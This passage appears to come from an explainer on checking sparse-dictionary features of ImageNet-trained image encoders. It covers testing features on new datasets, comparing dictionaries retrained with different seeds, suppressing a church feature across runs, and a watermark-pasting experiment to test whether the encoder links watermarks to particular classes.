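The easiest check is to see how a feature responds to new pictures. Lim and colleagues found that most of their features kept their meaning on specialised datasets. This check can correct a feature's name, but it can't add features for subjects that ImageNet lacks. Adding those requires training a new dictionary on other pictures, as Daujotas did in moving from ImageNet to 5 million web images.

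Retraining a dictionary with a new seed doesn't reliably show which features come from the encoder. A feature that appears in every run may still come from ImageNet, since every run used the same images. Features that correspond to something real in the encoder may also disappear, because the new dictionary can divide the same information differently, for example into separate breeds instead of one feature for dogs.

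Comparing the effects of features avoids part of this problem. Flovik trained ten dictionaries of the ResNet from different starting points and suppressed the main church feature in each. The learned features varied between runs, but stronger suppression reduced accuracy on churches in much the same way across runs. So every dictionary captured something the ResNet relies on to recognize churches, even if they used different directions to represent it.

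The most direct test for watermarks is to paste the same one onto a thousand photographs and compare each with its unmarked copy. If the feature doesn't respond, the watermarks in its grid were incidental. If it responds but the class scores stay the same, the encoder detects watermarks without using them for those classes. If the scores shift towards one class, the encoder has learned to associate watermarks with it. Pasting a blank strip of the same size onto a third set of copies would show whether the feature responds to the lettering or to any overlay.
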